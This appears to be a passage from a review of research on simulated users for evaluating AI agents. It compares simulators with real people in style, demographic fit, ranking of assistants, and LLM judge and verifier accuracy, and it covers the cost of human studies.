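GPT-4o used a polite expression such as "please" in 49.0% of its messages, while people did in 15.3%. Doubling the smaller percentage and dividing by the sum of the two gives a politeness similarity of about 48 out of 100 (100 × 30.6 / 64.3). The index averages four groups of habits with two other components, which measure how closely simulated users match real ones in the agent's success rates and in their ratings of the agent. Groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another, and the best of the 31 simulators, DeepSeek V3.1, scored 76.0.

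| Component | People compared with people | DeepSeek V3.1 compared with people |
|---|---|---|
| Communication style | 87.4 | 45.1 |
| Information given | 97.9 | 86.6 |
| Clarification | 88.0 | 74.5 |
| Reaction to errors | 93.5 | 87.6 |
| Ratings of the agent | 97.4 | 74.3 |
| Task success | 91.9 | 88.1 |

About two thirds of the gap comes from communication style and ratings. The task success score, which matters most for a benchmark that reports pass rates, is only four points below the agreement between groups of people. A simulator can therefore write very differently from people and still estimate fairly well how often the agent succeeds, but it would be poor at predicting whether customers liked the agent.

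No obvious prompt removes the differences between simulated and real users. In a trial on 50 tasks, Zhou and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, express uncertainty and show frustration. Its politeness moved closer to the human level, but it sounded uncertain about twice as often as people did, and its index fell from 70.9 to 64.6. Seshadri and colleagues had somewhat more success with a simpler instruction to be less polite, which reduced the gap for some groups of participants.

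#### Which people

A simulated user can match one group of real users better than another. In the American sample of Seshadri and colleagues, the agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with white participants who spoke Standard American English and 39.4% of the time with Black participants who spoke African American Vernacular English. The simulated customer was off by an average of 11.7 points for the first group and 20.3 for the second. The difference in success was largest among people aged 55 and over (52.1% and 33.4%), although only 22 participants in the second group were that old. Differences between countries were smaller and not statistically significant.

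A single human average would hide this difference, as a single simulator does. Zhou and colleagues' participants all lived in the United States, and 89% gave English as their main language. A language model also removed conversations in which participants hadn't followed the instructions well. This probably removed careless participants, but it may also have left a group more cooperative than real customers.

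### Training a model to be the user

Most simulators are assistants instructed to act like a user, which may be why they are so polite and thorough. Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025), in *Flipping the Dialogue*, instead trained models on the user's side of about 344,000 real ChatGPT conversations. For each conversation, GPT-4o wrote a general summary of what the user wanted. The models learned to predict the user's next message from this summary and the conversation so far, and to recognize when a user would stop. The summary leaves out details because a simulator with a complete description tends to copy it.

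The larger model, UserLM-8b, predicted real users' messages much better than the prompted assistants did, including in a separate collection of conversations. Its opening messages scored 94.6% on a measure of vocabulary diversity, compared with 94.0% for real users' and 74.4% for GPT-4o's. When UserLM-8b replaced GPT-4o as the user in coding and math conversations, the success rate of a GPT-4o assistant fell from 74.6% to 57.4%.

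Naous and colleagues interpret the lower score as the more realistic one, which is plausible because real users phrase requests indirectly and leave things out. But a simulator that garbles the request also lowers the score. UserLM-8b did badly in Zhou and colleagues' customer-service test, with an index of 62.0. It sometimes introduced itself as the customer service agent, and its messages contained nearly twice as many names, numbers and other identifiers as people's. The agent succeeded less often with UserLM-8b and the three other specialized simulators in that test than with people, which Zhou and colleagues attribute to the simulators' trouble following complicated instructions.

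The two evaluations require different skills from the simulated user. UserLM-8b learned to continue ordinary chats from a general goal, while τ-bench requires the customer to stick to specific facts and conditions. UserLM-8b may therefore be the better choice for simulating ordinary chats but the worse one for τ-bench. In either case, a lower score for the assistant is evidence of a more realistic user only if the assistant scores similarly with real people.

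### Ranking assistants

A simulator could get every score wrong by the same amount and still rank assistants correctly. *SimulatorArena* (Dou, Galley and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 909 conversations between 107 people and nine assistants. Participants chose a math problem to get help with or a topic to write a document about, and rated the assistant from 1 to 10. A language model then played the user on the same tasks, and another model rated the assistant.

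The researchers gave some simulators a profile of the person they were imitating, covering traits such as message length, spelling, math knowledge and how the person reacts to suggestions. The table shows rank correlations between simulated and human ratings. The 27 groups come from splitting each assistant's conversations by problem difficulty or document type.

| Simulator | Tutoring, 27 groups | Tutoring, 9 assistants | Documents, 27 groups | Documents, 9 assistants |
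|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic prompt | 0.55 | 0.90 | 0.26 | 0.27 |
| Prompt with reasoning | 0.61 | 0.97 | 0.55 | 0.22 |
| Best profile | 0.77 | 0.88 | 0.70 | 0.37 |

Dou and colleagues emphasize the results for groups, where profiles clearly help. Someone choosing an assistant would care more about how the nine assistants rank. All three simulators ranked them nearly correctly in tutoring, where the profile made no clear difference, but none did in document writing.

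The likely reason is that people gave most of the writing assistants almost the same rating. Seven of the nine averaged between 8.45 and 8.82, whereas ratings in tutoring ranged from 5.61 to 8.41. The seven had little real order for a simulator to reproduce, and another group of people might have ranked them differently. When two people worked on the same document topic with the same assistant, their ratings differed by more than one point 42% of the time.

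The benefit of profiles may also be smaller in practice, because the researchers extracted each profile from the same conversation whose rating they wanted to predict. If a student became frustrated because the tutor was bad, the profile could include that frustration, which is evidence about the tutor. A fairer test would use a profile from one conversation to predict the same person's rating of another.

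### Judges and verifiers

Many of these studies also rely on an LLM judge, which can be wrong even if the simulated user is realistic. Judges seem better at comparing assistants than at estimating how satisfied people are. When GPT-4o rated the human conversations in SimulatorArena, its ratings of the groups correlated with people's at 0.83 to 0.89. In the study by Zhou and colleagues, GPT-5.1 gave the same conversations much higher ratings than the participants did. On a three-point scale for how human the agent felt, its ratings averaged 1.11 points higher. These results are compatible, because adding a point to every rating doesn't change the order.

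Judges agree with people more when the question is narrow. In TurnFlow, where the judge only extracts evidence, verdicts based on different judge models agreed 92–96% of the time and matched human verdicts in 88–90% of 50 cases. In UserSWE, the judge does more, including writing the user's next message. A model from another company reviewed each decision and rewrote 40.9% of them. GPT-5.6 Sol rewrote 62% of the decisions it reviewed and Claude Opus 5 rewrote 25%, so the amount of correction depends heavily on the reviewer.

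When the task produces a working program or a change to a database, a verifier can replace the judge, but its result may differ from the user's judgment. τ-bench's verifier checks whether the database ends up in exactly the right state. In Zhou and colleagues' study, participants thought the agent had succeeded in 70.6% of the conversations that the verifier marked as failures. They thought it had failed or only partly succeeded in 33% of the conversations marked as successes.

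Verifier errors probably explain some of these disagreements, and auditors have found errors in this version of τ-bench. In others the verifier may be right, because a customer who sees a friendly confirmation can't tell that the agent refunded the wrong item. So human ratings are not automatically the better measure of task success, though they are better for measuring effort and tone, which a database check leaves out.

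### Which findings should hold up

Changing the simulator has moved scores by up to four points in TurnFlow, eight in SWE-INTERACT and nine in τ-bench. A difference of this size between two assistants is therefore weak evidence that one is better, unless it persists with another simulator. The leading agents in UserSWE and SWE-INTERACT score too closely for either benchmark to show which is best for real developers.

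Large gaps between one model's results are more likely to hold for real users, though the exact figures may differ. The leading coding agents lost about 20 points or more with every simulated developer that Raghavendra and colleagues tried. In TurnFlow, changing the simulator made far less difference than the gap between tracking constraints and objecting to growing plans.

A large gap isn't enough on its own, however, because a flaw that affects every model can also produce one. When a conversation is compared with a single complete request, only the conversation involves a simulator, so the simulator's errors don't cancel out. If the simulated user never states a necessary requirement, as may have happened in some of Intent-Eval's database tasks, every model will appear to do worse in conversation. Researchers can check whether the user's messages together contain everything the verifier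 requires.

Evidence from real people matters most for results about how users react, such as whether clarifying questions annoy them, how often they notice a mistake, and when they give up. This is because a simulated user's reactions largely reflect its instructions and training.

Zhou and colleagues recommend testing agents broadly with simulators and then having people complete a smaller set of easy and hard tasks from each domain. This approach works much better for detecting large effects than for separating closely ranked agents. If success falls from 50% to 26%, about 60 separate human conversations per condition give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Distinguishing 48% from 52% with the same reliability would take about 2,450 per condition. At $6 a conversation, roughly what Dou and colleagues paid, the first study would cost about $700 and the second about $29,000. Long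 coding sessions with professional developers would cost far more.
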